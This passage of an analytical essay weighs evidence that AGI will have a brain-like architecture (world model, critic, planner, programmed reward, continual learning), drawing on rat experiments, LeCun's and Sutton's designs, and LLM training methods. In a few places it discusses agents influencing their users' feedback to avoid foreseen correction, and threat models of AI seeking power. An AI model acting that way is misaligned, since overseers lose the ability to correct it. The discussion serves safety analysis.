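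Byrnes thinks the same mechanism explains both results: innate circuits can override the critic's guess when they receive a more specific prediction, such as an imminent salty taste. He suggests that these specific predictions fade quickly when an outcome is even a few steps or seconds away, whereas the critic's guess extends much further ahead. The salt arrived as soon as the lever went back into the wall, so the innate circuits received a clear prediction of salt. The thirsty rats had to press a lever, walk to a container and open a flap, so at the lever they had only the critic's guess to rely on, and the critic had learned nothing about thirst.

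One detail from the original experiments supports him. Balleine found that rats trained while hungry went on pressing the lever when they were full, but did not often go on to open the flap where the food was. The flap was nearer to the food, and there their behaviour matched their needs. (The food's smell might have helped, but Byrnes says that a later experiment confirmed the effect of distance.)

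This is a good explanation, but Byrnes arrived at it after the results were known and after an earlier attempt, *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, which he has marked as deprecated because it contains "lots of mistakes and confusions". If the new explanation is right, newly deprived rats should no longer rush towards the lever when the salt comes long enough after it. Someone could test this with the original equipment.

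If Byrnes is right, innate drives directly check only what is about to happen, and long-range plans depend on what the critic has learned. This is slightly worrying for an artificial agent, because an error would matter most in its long-range plans.

### Innate drives and cell types

If evolution produced a complicated reward function, the brain's anatomy should show some sign of it. Biologists have recently catalogued the cell types in the whole mouse brain and found thousands. Most of the variety is in deeper areas such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, rather than in the cortex, where many had expected it. Different parts of the cortex, striatum and cerebellum mostly repeat the same few types.

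*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) explains this by distinguishing a learning subsystem from a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem can use copies of the same circuit for faces, music or mathematics, because what each copy learns depends on its input. It can therefore grow without many new kinds of cell. The steering subsystem contains innate rules, and each rule needs a different circuit. Chen and Macosko compare this subsystem to tax software, with its long list of special cases, and describe it as the organism's reward function. They note that in rodents, stimulating particular groups of cells in the steering subsystem can produce thirst, itching, nausea or something like loneliness.

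Chen and Macosko's paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it isn't independent support for Byrnes, because they credit him with inspiring the idea of the two subsystems. The cell counts don't depend on his theory, but they have other possible explanations. The paper's main example of a complicated innate circuit is swallowing, which is a reflex rather than a reward and involves coordinating dozens of muscles and adjusting to breathing. Many of the specialised cells may control breathing, temperature and posture and have little to do with how the cortex learns goals. The atlases show that a lot of innate machinery exists, but the stimulation experiments are better evidence that some of it provides motivation.

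Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who argued for Byrnes's theory in Asterisk, also uses the cell types as evidence. He argues that AI researchers have largely mastered two of the ingredients of learning, architectures and learning rules, but have neglected the training signals that determine what a system learns. He thinks they still have the most to learn from the brain about these signals.

Byrnes's best example is the songbird. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond according to whether a note comes out closer to or further from the memorised version. When the bird sings to a potential mate instead of practising, the same circuits suppress the error signals. The reward for a note therefore depends on a learned memory and on the social situation, so it can't be a fixed function of the sound. Byrnes's account of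 how innate drives respond to learned ideas, such as friendship, depends on rewards of this kind.

Marblestone also points to fruit flies, which have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that send signals to different compartments of the fly's learning centre. This fits Byrnes's proposal that the brain learns many specific predictions as well as one overall value. Researchers have also found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus for social isolation and for mating.

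These examples make it plausible that brains have many innate teaching signals, some of them sophisticated, but none directly tests Byrnes's proposal that people have hundreds of predictors. Marblestone says the theory is "far from validated in its details" and thinks testing it properly would take large brain-mapping projects and several years. Byrnes himself presents it only as a hypothesis.

### Could an AI do the same?

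Most AI researchers assume that the brain is a physical system whose operations a computer can reproduce. If they are right and the brain has all five features, an AI could in principle work the same way.

Much of the evidence comes from rodents, including experiments on salt-starved rats and on mice sniffing odours. If these are good evidence for the architecture, then rodents have it too, but they don't have general intelligence. So having the five features can't be what separates a general intelligence from a rat. People must have either much more of the same thing or something else as well.

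Byrnes leans towards the view that human brains differ from other animals' mainly in having more of the same thing. In *Two subsystems*, the third post in his series on brain-like AGI (last revised in January 2026), he compares the telencephalon's share of the brain in different animals. This region mostly overlaps with the cortex and other parts that he thinks learn from scratch. It makes up 87% of brain volume in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 77% in certain parrots, 51% in chickens, 45% in crocodiles and 22% in frogs. Chen and Macosko note that the human cortex doubled in size compared with the chimpanzee's in about 6 million years, which they suggest was too quick for evolution to have redesigned it. If size is most of the difference, developers can add it far more easily than evolution could. But somebody would still have to discover any special trick that people also have, and the list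 of five features contains no clue to what it is.

It is also unclear how much of the brain's innate machinery an AI would need. Byrnes thinks developers could leave most of it out, in which case a long catalogue of specialised cells would not necessarily make the brain harder to copy. He thinks an AGI would need a drive for curiosity, at least early in training, and perhaps a drive to pay attention to people, language or technology, but not hunger or a fear of spiders. In his view it would not need kindness either, since some sociopaths are highly competent despite lacking many of the usual social instincts.

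This is reasonable, but nobody has raised a human brain with only a drive for curiosity. Marblestone emphasises how finely evolution tuned intermediate rewards, such as those for play and exploration, so that young animals would learn useful skills by the time they needed them. Finding such rewards could take developers a long time if general intelligence depends on many of them. If only a few are needed, brain-like AGI could come sooner but lack the drives that make people care about one another.

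### Birds and airships

Even a complete theory of the brain would not tell us what developers will build. It was clear from birds that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but someone who reasoned from birds in 1780 would have been wrong about what would come first. The first aircraft to carry people were lighter than air. People first left the ground in a balloon, in 1783, and Henri Giffard flew a steam-powered airship in 1852, half a century before the Wright brothers flew their aeroplane.

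Developers who start from the brain may keep the parts that help and replace the others, as the Wright brothers did when they borrowed from birds. The Wrights watched how birds twisted their wings to keep their balance and built a similar control into their aeroplane, but they used a propeller instead of flapping wings. AI developers might drop continual learning, for instance, if a fixed system with good notes turned out to be cheaper and easier to test.

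AI research has already moved away from neuroscience once. Marblestone recalls that DeepMind's 2013 Atari-playing system drew on research on dopamine and on how the hippocampus replays memories. By around 2020, many researchers had concluded that simple methods with large amounts of data and computing power worked better than hand-crafted details, whether brain-inspired or not. The transformer, which made today's language models possible, owes little to neuroscience. Marblestone acknowledges that if such models prove sufficient for AGI, Byrnes's account of the brain will contribute little to AI safety.

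Aeroplanes eventually replaced airships for most purposes. Similarly, a brain-like AGI could overtake a different design that came first. But unlike an airship, the earlier AGI might help researchers build the brain-like one, or it might work so well that they see no need to build it.

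## Researchers' designs for general agents, and their forecasts

Several researchers have published plans to build something like the design Byrnes predicts. Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton have each described a general agent with a learned world model, a critic and a planner, and each has since founded a company. Their designs are therefore evidence about what people will try to build, as well as what some experts think would work.

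### LeCun's modules

An adolescent can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, but a machine that learns by trial and error needs far more. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, then at New York University and Meta, attributed the difference to the adolescent's model of how the physical world behaves. He proposed an agent that learns such a model mostly by watching.

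Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* divides the agent into six modules. Each is differentiable, meaning one can calculate how a small change in its input would change its output.

| Module | What it does | Nearest part of Byrnes's 2021 diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Configurator | Prepares the other modules for the current task and sets subgoals | None |
| Perception | Estimates the current state of the world | World model |
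| World model | Predicts what would follow from proposed actions and fills in what perception misses | World model |
| Cost: fixed part | Scores how uncomfortable a state is | Reward function |
| Cost: trainable part | Predicts future discomfort | Critic |
| Actor | Proposes sequences of actions and improves them | Planner and actor |
| Short-term memory | Stores states together with their costs | None |

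A cost is a reward with its sign reversed, so the agent tries to keep it low. The cost module adds two numbers for each state s:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, which the developers write and the agent can never change. It is a weighted sum of terms for things like physical damage and low battery. LeCun suggests it could also include terms for curiosity, enjoying people's company and finding their pain unpleasant. TC is the trainable critic. In the simplest version, the agent retrieves an old state from memory, looks up the intrinsic cost recorded a certain time after that state, and adjusts the critic to predict it.

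The configurator can direct the agent towards a subgoal by changing the weights in both the intrinsic cost and the critic. LeCun would let it adjust the critic quite freely, but he is wary of complicated adjustments to the intrinsic cost because they could make the agent's basic drives, including any that serve as safety guardrails, hard to control.

### One planning cycle

Suppose a car with this design approaches a bend at 8 metres per second. Its perception module turns the camera image into a latent state, and the cost module scores that state. The actor proposes taking the bend at the present speed, the world model predicts what would follow, and the cost module scores the predicted states. Say the intrinsic cost of sliding at speed v comes to v²/10 and the critic puts the cost of arriving late at 10 − v. The total is:

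F(v) = v²/10 + 10 − v

At 8 metres per second, the total cost is 8.4. Because the modules are differentiable, the actor can calculate that the total rises by 0.6 per unit of speed at that point, so it should propose a lower speed. With a step size of 2, the next proposal is 8 − 2 × 0.6 = 6.8, which lowers the total to about 7.8. Further rounds bring the proposals close to 5, where the total is 7.5 and no small change in speed would reduce it.

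The car then carries out only the first action of the plan, a touch on the brake, and repeats the cycle with a new image. It stores the states and costs in memory for training the critic later.

This kind of planning is slow, and LeCun's agent has a single world model, so it can work on only one demanding task at a time. He therefore also gives the actor a policy that acts without planning. The agent trains this policy to imitate the results of its planning, much as MuZero trains its actor to match its search, so that it can eventually use a skill without planning each action.

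### How far this departs from reinforcement learning

The car slowed down without ever having skidded. An agent without a world model would have had to find the best speed by trial and error. LeCun's agent contains the cost function and can apply it to imagined futures. For this reason he considers the design closer to optimal control, the branch of engineering that calculates the best inputs for a known system, than to reinforcement learning.

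LeCun also expects the agent to learn relatively little from reward. In slides for an April colloquium, LeCun (2022) estimated that a reward signal supplies a few bits of information on some samples, while predicting video supplies millions of bits on every sample. The agent would therefore learn most of its parameters through prediction.

By Byrnes's definitions, though, LeCun's design is still a fairly clear case of actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. Its fixed intrinsic cost serves as a programmed reward function, and LeCun compares his way of training the critic to a standard actor-critic method. The main difference is that the agent uses the fixed function before it acts as well as afterwards. Demski had suggested such an arrangement to Byrnes, and the salt-starved rats seemed to behave as if they had one. The agent still needs the critic to evaluate whatever lies beyond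 the part of the future it can simulate.

The fixed part faces the problem of the unlabelled world model, which Byrnes's scorecard is meant to solve. A term for low battery can be computed directly from a gauge, but a term for human pain requires a way to identify pain in the agent's own latent states. LeCun names such terms without explaining how to write them.

LeCun called the configurator the most mysterious part of his proposal and left open how it could learn to divide a complex task into subgoals. He also did not know whether a version of the world model that predicts at several levels of abstraction could learn from video.

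### A test with robot arms

In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes, LeCun and colleagues tested part of the design on real robots. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a type of model that predicts a representation of what it will see instead of the pixels. Such a model can predict the path of a thrown ball without predicting every leaf on the tree behind it. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes this as a move from generating the future to predicting the parts that are predictable and relevant.

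Assran and colleagues first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video, hiding parts of each clip and training the network to predict the representation of the hidden parts. They then froze this network and trained a second one, with about 300 million parameters, to predict how the representation changes when a robot arm moves. They trained the second network on less than 62 hours of video from Droid, a collection of recordings in which people operate a robot arm remotely. It also received the position of the arm's gripper in each frame, but no rewards and no information about what the operator was trying to do or whether it worked.

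To give the robot a goal, a person shows it a photograph of the desired result. The planner looks for actions a that minimise the distance between the predicted representation and that of the photograph:

E(a) = ‖predicted state after a − goal state‖₁

The bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between the numbers in the two representations. If the goal is (3, 3) and one action leads to (2, 5) while another leads to (3, 4), the distances are 3 and 1, so the second action is better. The real representations contain hundreds of thousands of numbers. In one comparison, the planner tried 800 candidate actions, drew new candidates from around the best ones, and did this ten times. It took 16 seconds to choose each movement.

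Assran and colleagues tested the same model in two laboratories that do not appear in Droid, running each task ten times in each. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates human operators. Octo had learned from more than a million recordings of various robots and then from all of Droid. The table gives average success rates.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
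| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it elsewhere | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it elsewhere | 10% | 65% |

This is good evidence that a model can learn much of what it needs from passive video and then learn the effects of its own actions from a small amount of robot data. The precision of the numbers is less clear, because picking up and placing a box succeeded far more often than just grasping one, even though the longer task includes a grasp. The two tasks may have differed in how they were set up or scored.

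The second laboratory also tried planning with Cosmos, an Nvidia model that generates video. Planning each movement took four minutes, even with a tenth as many candidates, and no attempt to pick something up and place it succeeded. This supports LeCun's preference for models that leave out irrelevant detail, at least when computation is limited.

These tests left out most of LeCun's agent. The robot had no configurator, intrinsic cost, critic or learned habits, and it did not learn while in use. Its planner improved its actions by sampling candidates, so the tests did not show whether following the slope of the cost, as in the example of the car on the bend, would work.

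The robot's difficulties suggest what a critic might add. To move a cup across the table, the arm first has to go to the cup, which may not make the scene look more like the final photograph. Assran and colleagues therefore gave the robot two intermediate photographs, one of the gripper holding the cup and one of the cup near its destination. The robot worked towards each for a fixed number of steps. A critic that had learned to value holding the cup could have made the first photograph unnecessary. Planning further ahead might also have helped, but the model's errors build up over longer predictions, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length.

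(The camera was another weakness. The model had to guess from the image which way the arm would move, and Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.)

### Sutton's common model

Sutton proposed much the same parts earlier in 2022, in *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker*. He argued that psychology, AI, economics, control theory and neuroscience share a picture of a decision maker, though they use different words for it. The decision maker receives inputs, produces outputs and has a goal. It contains a part that perceives the situation, one that chooses actions, one that evaluates how well things are going, and a model of the world.

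These correspond closely to LeCun's perception module, actor, critic and world model. However, the common model is meant to contain only what the fields agree on. It has to fit a person, a company's purchasing strategy and a thermostat's controller equally well, so it is too general for anyone to build AGI from it.

### OaK

Sutton's OaK architecture is more specific. The name stands for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as "walk towards the square until you get there". The agent's knowledge is what it has learned about the results of following its options.

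Amii's *The OaK Architecture*, the announcement of a talk Sutton gave in August 2025, calls it a model-based reinforcement learning architecture in which every component learns continually. The agent also keeps creating new abstractions in a cycle of five steps, which MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, lists in plain words. For the commuter, the cycle might go like this:

1. She creates a feature, which is something she can detect in her situation, such as being at the square.
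2. She sets herself the subtask of bringing that feature about.
3. She learns an option that solves the subtask, in this case a reliable way of getting to the square.
4. She learns a model of the option, including where she ends up, how long it takes and what reward she collects on the way.
5. She plans with that model.

If an option takes k steps and brings a discounted reward R along the way, its value is:

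R + γᵏ × V(state where the option ends)

The walk from home to the square takes two steps and brings no reward. With γ = 0.9 and a value of 10 for the square, the option is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. Ordinary planning would give the same value, but she needs to imagine only one event to get it.

The benefit grows quickly as she plans further ahead. With three possible movements at each step, there are about 3.5 billion sequences of 20 movements. If she instead plans with three options that each last five movements, she has only 81 sequences to consider over the same 20 movements. She may miss the best route, but she can plan much further ahead. DreamerV3, by contrast, simulated less than a second of Minecraft at a time.

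The cycle can then repeat. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way* explains that features that prove useful for planning become the material for more abstract ones. A feature for being at the square might lead to one for having arrived on time, which might lead to one for having a good reputation at work. In principle, this process could find the intermediate goals that people had to supply for Dreamer 4 and for the robot arms. It might also answer LeCun's question about how an agent could learn to choose subgoals. Byrnes's microscope-designing agent needs a very similar process.

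OaK also gives each learned parameter its own step size, which the agent learns too, instead of using one step size α for all of them. The commuter's estimate of how late the tram is running should change quickly, because roadworks come and go, but her estimate of the distance to the square should hardly change. An agent with a single step size would either be slow to adjust to the roadworks or keep changing estimates that were already correct.

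OaK is the closest published match to the five features. Its goals are broader than any existing system's, since the agent should start out knowing nothing about its particular world and be limited in sophistication only by computing power. According to MIT's newspaper The Tech (2026), Sutton stressed at the university in May 2026 that an agent must be able to become more complex while running, so that people can take pride in what it has worked out for itself.

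Nobody has built a complete OaK agent, and the design is clearer about what Sutton thinks is missing than about how to supply it. Sutton and colleagues have tried the later steps of the cycle in small artificial worlds, but creating good features without human help is much harder. According to The Decoder, Sutton says OaK is out of reach for now because it depends on algorithms that can learn continually. The abstract for *The Oak Architecture*, his talk at the leading AI conference NeurIPS, also points to the many separate pieces of work that contribute to his vision.

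### Where reward should come from

OaK assumes that any goal can be expressed as a single reward signal but does not specify who writes it. David Silver, who led work on AlphaGo, took up this question with Sutton in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They predict that agents will soon learn mainly from their own interactions with the world, over long periods, because human data is running out and cannot contain discoveries that nobody has made.

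Silver and Sutton object to rewarding an agent according to what an expert thinks of its action in advance. An expert can judge a cake recipe by reading it, but someone who eats the cake can say how it tastes. If the recipe is better than it looks, the agent can learn this only from the taster. They call rewards based on an action's results "grounded", and suggest that these could include exam results, carbon dioxide levels, profit and "likes".

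*Reward is enough* (2021), which Silver and Sutton wrote with Satinder Singh and Doina Precup, had argued that one simple reward might be enough to produce broad intelligence, because maximising it in a rich environment could require many abilities. But users want to give an agent different goals, and few want it to pursue a single number. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest using a neural network to combine the signals according to the user's request, and training this network on the user's feedback.

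Suppose a user asks an agent to improve his fitness, and it begins with this reward:

reward = thousands of steps walked + hours slept

A moderate plan with 8,000 steps and 8 hours of sleep a day scores 16. A harsh plan with 20,000 steps and 5 hours of sleep scores 25, so the agent recommends the harsh one. The user then reports that he is exhausted. If his feedback raises the weight on sleep from 1 to 5, the moderate plan scores 48 and the harsh plan 45, so the agent recommends the moderate one instead. A few complaints can thus guide a large amount of learning from heart rates and step counts.

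It is hard to say whether this counts as a programmed reward function, because the weights are learned but the developers choose to train them on the user's satisfaction. Silver and Sutton note that one could treat the user's feedback as the agent's real reward and the weighted signals as a way to get more of it.

In that case, the agent may have a reason to influence the feedback. Silver and Sutton think people could often correct a bad reward function by trial and error, for example before an agent told to make paperclips had used up the Earth's resources, though they say there is no guarantee. This is plausible for an agent that recommends too many steps, but much less reassuring for one that can foresee the correction. Byrnes worries about the latter case, and in his reply to their essay he argued that the technical alignment problem remains unsolved.

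Silver and Sutton also allow for a wider range of architectures than OaK does. They say that an agent could learn from experience by changing its parameters or by adapting to its short-term context. Only the first would be the kind of continual learning that Byrnes assumes. They also suggest that a language model could choose actions during planning or simulate their consequences, so the agent they describe could be a language model with a planner attached.

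| Feature | LeCun's design | OaK | Silver and Sutton's agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Learned, largely by observation | Learned from the agent's own experience, with a part for each option | Learned, and corrected as the agent goes along |
| Critic | Learned | Learned | Learned |
| Planner | Improves a sequence of actions before acting | Plans with models of options | Plans with the world model, perhaps with help from a language model |
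| Source of reward | A fixed intrinsic cost | One reward signal, from a source left open | Signals from the world, combined according to the user's feedback |
| Continual learning | Allowed, but not the focus | In every component | Central, but not necessarily in the parameters |

### The reasons behind the designs

LeCun argues for a world model mainly because it reduces how much real-world experience an agent needs. This argument is persuasive for robots and cars, where trials are slow and mistakes can be dangerous. It matters less for mathematics or programming, because a computer can run millions of trials cheaply. Developers who mainly want to automate software work may therefore see little reason to build a world model.

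LeCun and Sutton both want agents that can plan over long periods by thinking in larger units than single movements. A planner that considers every movement of a hand will never manage to plan a week ahead. Their arguments support each other because they reach this problem from different directions. But OaK's cycle has not produced long plans in a complex world, and LeCun called hierarchical planning largely unsolved.

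Silver and Sutton's most important reason is that an agent has to learn from consequences to discover anything new. Sutton's slides for the Deep RL Course present the whole history of AI as a reluctant movement towards experience, first by giving agents inputs and actions, then by using experience to define goals, represent situations and hold knowledge. This is a strong argument for some kind of reinforcement learning but a much weaker one for a particular architecture, because a language model can also run an experiment and learn from the result. AlphaProof, for example, learned from consequences without a learned world model.

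All three researchers also appeal to animals. They agree that animals learn quickly, keep learning and act on innate drives, but disagree about how the brain does this. LeCun thinks the amygdala plays a role like that of his intrinsic cost and that the critic may be partly in the prefrontal cortex. Byrnes assigns both to other regions, so he and LeCun probably did not both derive the design from the brain. They may have started from reinforcement learning and looked for matching regions.

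### Whether the agreement is independent

The apparent agreement between Byrnes, LeCun, Silver and Sutton would be stronger evidence if they had reached their opinions separately. Suppose the odds in favour of the architecture start at 1 to 4 (a probability of 20%) and each independent endorsement doubles them. Four independent endorsements would raise the odds to 4 to 1 (80%). If the four researchers amount to only two independent sources, the odds rise to 1 to 1 (50%).

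Silver and Sutton are not independent sources. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* notes that Silver was once Sutton's PhD student, and they have written together repeatedly. One of Byrnes's reasons for expecting the design is MuZero, which is partly Silver's work. The agreement between fields in Sutton's common model is also only partly independent, since TD learning passed from psychology to AI and then to neuroscience.

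LeCun is the most independent of the four. He comes from research on neural networks for vision, he traces planning with a model back to control engineering in the 1950s, and he explicitly rejects the claim that reward is enough. But he says that almost all of his ideas have appeared before, and he cites Sutton's Dyna among the earlier work.

When researchers share a background, the points they agree on despite other disagreements deserve the most attention. LeCun and Sutton differ on whether an agent should learn mainly by watching or by acting, and on how much reward can teach it, but both include a world model, a critic and a planner in their designs. Their agreement is therefore stronger evidence for those three features than for a programmed reward function or continual learning.

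Researchers who expect today's methods to reach AGI have little reason to design a new cognitive architecture, so a collection of such designs will make dissatisfaction with those methods look more common than it is.

### Stated probabilities and a survey

In 2026, Byrnes put the probability of sufficiently brain-like AGI at well over 50%. His idea of what is sufficiently brain-like is broad, so such an AGI might not have all five features. If there were a 70% chance of brain-like AGI, and a 70% chance that such an AGI would have all five features, the chance of both would be only 49%. A reader could therefore accept his forecast and still think the first AGI is slightly more likely than not to lack at least one of the features.

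The designers' statements are mostly about timing, and they do not fit together well. In 2022, LeCun thought his design would probably take many years to work out, and he described the world model as the main obstacle to progress in AI over the coming decades. Silver and Sutton wrote in 2025 that the transition to learning from experience was imminent and that existing technology, with well-chosen algorithms, was already a powerful enough foundation. That same year, Sutton said OaK was out of reach without better algorithms for continual learning. The last two claims can both be true only if agents can make this transition without being much like OaK.

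The presidential panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed a broader group of 475 people, most of them academics, for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. When asked about "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI, 76% said it was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

These people did not necessarily agree with Byrnes's prediction. Someone could doubt scaling because she thinks AI needs symbolic logic, a body, or an idea that nobody has had yet, or because she doubts that AGI is possible. The respondents were not a random sample of AI researchers, and academics may know less than developers about what the largest companies are trying. Respondents also had to decide for themselves whether the phrase "current approaches" included training language models by reinforcement learning, which has since become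 much more important.

Researchers who worry about AI do not all assume this architecture. *Threat Model Literature Review* (2022), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind, compares published accounts of how AI might cause a catastrophe. Ajeya Cotra, for example, imagined developers using human feedback to train one large neural network on many kinds of task. Joseph Carlsmith's argument requires an AI that makes plans and understands its strategic position, but does not depend on how the AI is built. The DeepMind team pictured developers scaling up a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data, and then fine-tuning it with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The team expected that few further fundamental innovations would be necessary. Its members included Rohin Shah, who had thought Byrnes's scenario a good one to consider.

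So even people whose job was to imagine dangerous AGI did not agree on the five features. This weakens the case that AGI will use this architecture more than the case that AGI could be dangerous, since several of the other accounts also end in an AI that plans to gain power.

### What the companies plan

Founding a company to build a design takes more commitment than making a forecast. In November 2025, LeCun announced that he was leaving Meta to found a company called Advanced Machine Intelligence. He said it would develop systems that understand the physical world, have persistent memory, can reason and can plan complex sequences of actions. This is recognisably his 2022 programme, with the emphasis on the world model and the planner. The announcement did not mention a critic or an intrinsic cost, and a company could sell useful world models to robot makers without building the whole agent.

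Silver has left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. *Era of Experience* (2026), a post on a personal website, puts the company's first funding round at around one billion dollars, reportedly the largest ever for a young European company. It also says the company is based on the essay Silver wrote with Sutton. If that is right, the company will probably rely heavily on reinforcement learning, but the essay is compatible with several architectures, including ones built around a language model.

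Sutton's company follows his published design most closely. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* reports that Sutton left Keen Technologies, the AI company of the games programmer John Carmack, to start Oak Lab with Khurram Javed. They aim to build an agent that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* says the company's website emphasises learning from experience rather than from large data sets. *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, describes Javed as Sutton's former student and reports that both consider synthetic data "a big mistake".

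Running an agent on 20 watts is still only a goal, but such an agent would be cheap to copy and hard to track, which would matter a great deal if Byrnes is right about its motives. The three companies make it more likely that somebody will seriously attempt an agent with most of the five features, and Silver's funding suggests that investors will pay for long-term work outside the usual approach. But the companies are competing with developers who already have capable products, large revenues and a method that keeps improving. To build the first AGI, the three companies would have to solve problems that their founders describe as open before those developers build it by another method.

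## Evidence from today's language models

These companies' main competitor is the LLM agent, an LLM that works in a loop. The LLM writes text, a program carries out any commands in the text, and the LLM reads the results before writing more. If LLM agents reach AGI first, Byrnes's prediction will have been wrong, unless the agents have acquired the five features by then. The agents already have some of these features in a loose sense.

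### How LLMs learn from reward

An LLM writes by picking a likely next token (a word or part of a word), adding it to the text so far (its context) and repeating. Developers first train it to predict text, then train it on examples of good answers, and then use reinforcement learning. The reward may come from people's ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Researchers call training on automatic checks reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR).

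The LLM is the actor, the text so far is the state, and each token is an action. The reward usually arrives only when the answer is complete, so the training method has to assign credit to individual tokens.

One solution is PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO trains a critic alongside the LLM. The critic, often a network of similar size, reads an unfinished answer and estimates the reward the finished answer will earn. Suppose its estimate is 0.5 halfway through a proof, 0.8 one line later and 0.2 a line after that. Ignoring discounting, the TD errors are +0.3 and −0.6, so training makes the first line more likely and the second less likely, even though neither earned any reward itself.

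PPO also limits how far one update can go. For each token it maximises:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

A is the advantage, or how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted, and ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function returns ρ limited to the range 0.8 to 1.2. If A is 1 and ρ is 1.5, the formula gives 1.2, and raising the token's probability further doesn't increase that value.

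Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), keeps this limit but drops the critic. The LLM writes several answers to the same question, and training compares them with one another:

A = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation

Suppose four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, including the sensible opening lines of a wrong answer. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, their rewards are equal and the LLM learns nothing from the question.

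Like a critic, the group's average estimates how well the LLM tends to do from the start of the question. Unlike a critic, it can't evaluate a half-finished answer, and it requires several attempts from the same starting point. This is easy to arrange for a maths problem but impossible for a task like founding a company. GRPO's success therefore shows that developers can do without a critic on short, repeatable tasks, but it provides little evidence about an agent that has a single long lifetime.

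DeepSeek also tried something closer to the assumed architecture. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on a model that learned to reason with GRPO, describes an attempt at a tree search like AlphaGo's, guided by a learned value model. DeepSeek gave up on this approach because text has far more possible continuations than a board game has moves, and because a good value model was hard to train. DeepSeek is only one team, but it tried a planner and a critic and chose to ship something simpler.

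The companies with the strongest models generally don't disclose which reinforcement learning algorithm they use, whether it includes a critic, exactly what they reward, or whether the finished product searches over several answers before showing one. Comparing these models with the five features is therefore partly guesswork based on models whose developers publish more.

| Feature | What LLM agents appear to have | Match |
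|---|---|---|
| World model | Knowledge of the world, in the same network that chooses actions | Partial, since it isn't a separate part |
| Critic | A second network during training with PPO, or an average over several answers with GRPO | Partial in training, and unclear in use |
| Planner | Written reasoning before acting | Partial, since it does some of the work of search |
| Programmed reward function | Automatic checks for some tasks and learned ratings for others | Fairly good in training, but absent once training stops |
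| Continual learning | Context and saved notes, usually with fixed parameters | Poor |

### Sutton and Patel on world models

In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton denied that LLMs have a world model, saying that they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Patel replied that an LLM will answer if asked how a user is likely to respond. Sutton agreed, but said that the model had no prediction "in the substantive sense", because it would not change if the user did something else. Patel pointed out that a model working on a maths problem often notices that its approach is wrong and starts again.

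Sutton conflates whether an LLM can predict events with whether it learns from its mistakes. His argument about prediction is weak, because the text that LLMs learn from includes error messages, laboratory results and accident reports, which a model can't predict well by knowing only what people like to say. If the theorem on general agents applies even roughly, an agent that achieves a wide range of multi-step goals must also have learned a good deal about what its actions lead to. Sutton's argument about learning is stronger, because an unexpected outcome during use normally doesn't change an LLM's parameters.

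ARC-AGI-3, a newer test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, bears on both questions. It consists of small games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules by acting and watching what happens. People can solve all of them. The best model scored about 0.5% at release, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reports that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% in the standard set-up. Some of this gain may come from training on similar games. Even so, it is hard to see how a system could do this well without predicting the results of its actions and revising its predictions within a game. Sutton's claim that LLMs do neither looks considerably weaker than it did in 2025.

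Sutton and Patel also disagreed about goals. Sutton said that predicting the next token is not a real goal, because the prediction does not influence which token comes next. Patel answered that a model trained to solve olympiad problems seems to have the goal of solving them. Sutton accepted this for mathematics, but said that working out the consequences of assumptions is different from learning the consequences of actions in the physical world. Software falls between the two, since a programmer often has to run a program to find out what it does. Sutton's objection applies well to an LLM that has only learned to predict text, but much less well to one that developers have rewarded for writing thousands of working programs.

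Patel's main argument was that an LLM is a good starting point for learning from experience because it already gets some answers right. A network with random parameters would almost never write a correct proof, so every reward in its group would be 0 and the GRPO formula would give it nothing to learn from. Sutton replied that starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly in practice. He suspects that researchers get attached to that knowledge and then lose to methods that need only experience and computing power.

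AlphaZero supports Sutton's view, since it learned Go without human games. But a random Go player wins half its games against another random player, so it has something to learn from, whereas a system that founded companies by acting at random would almost never succeed. Dreamer-type agents can learn about the world before they find any reward, which could give a system without human text a way around this problem, but so far they have done this only in games and other simple environments.

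### Written reasoning in place of search

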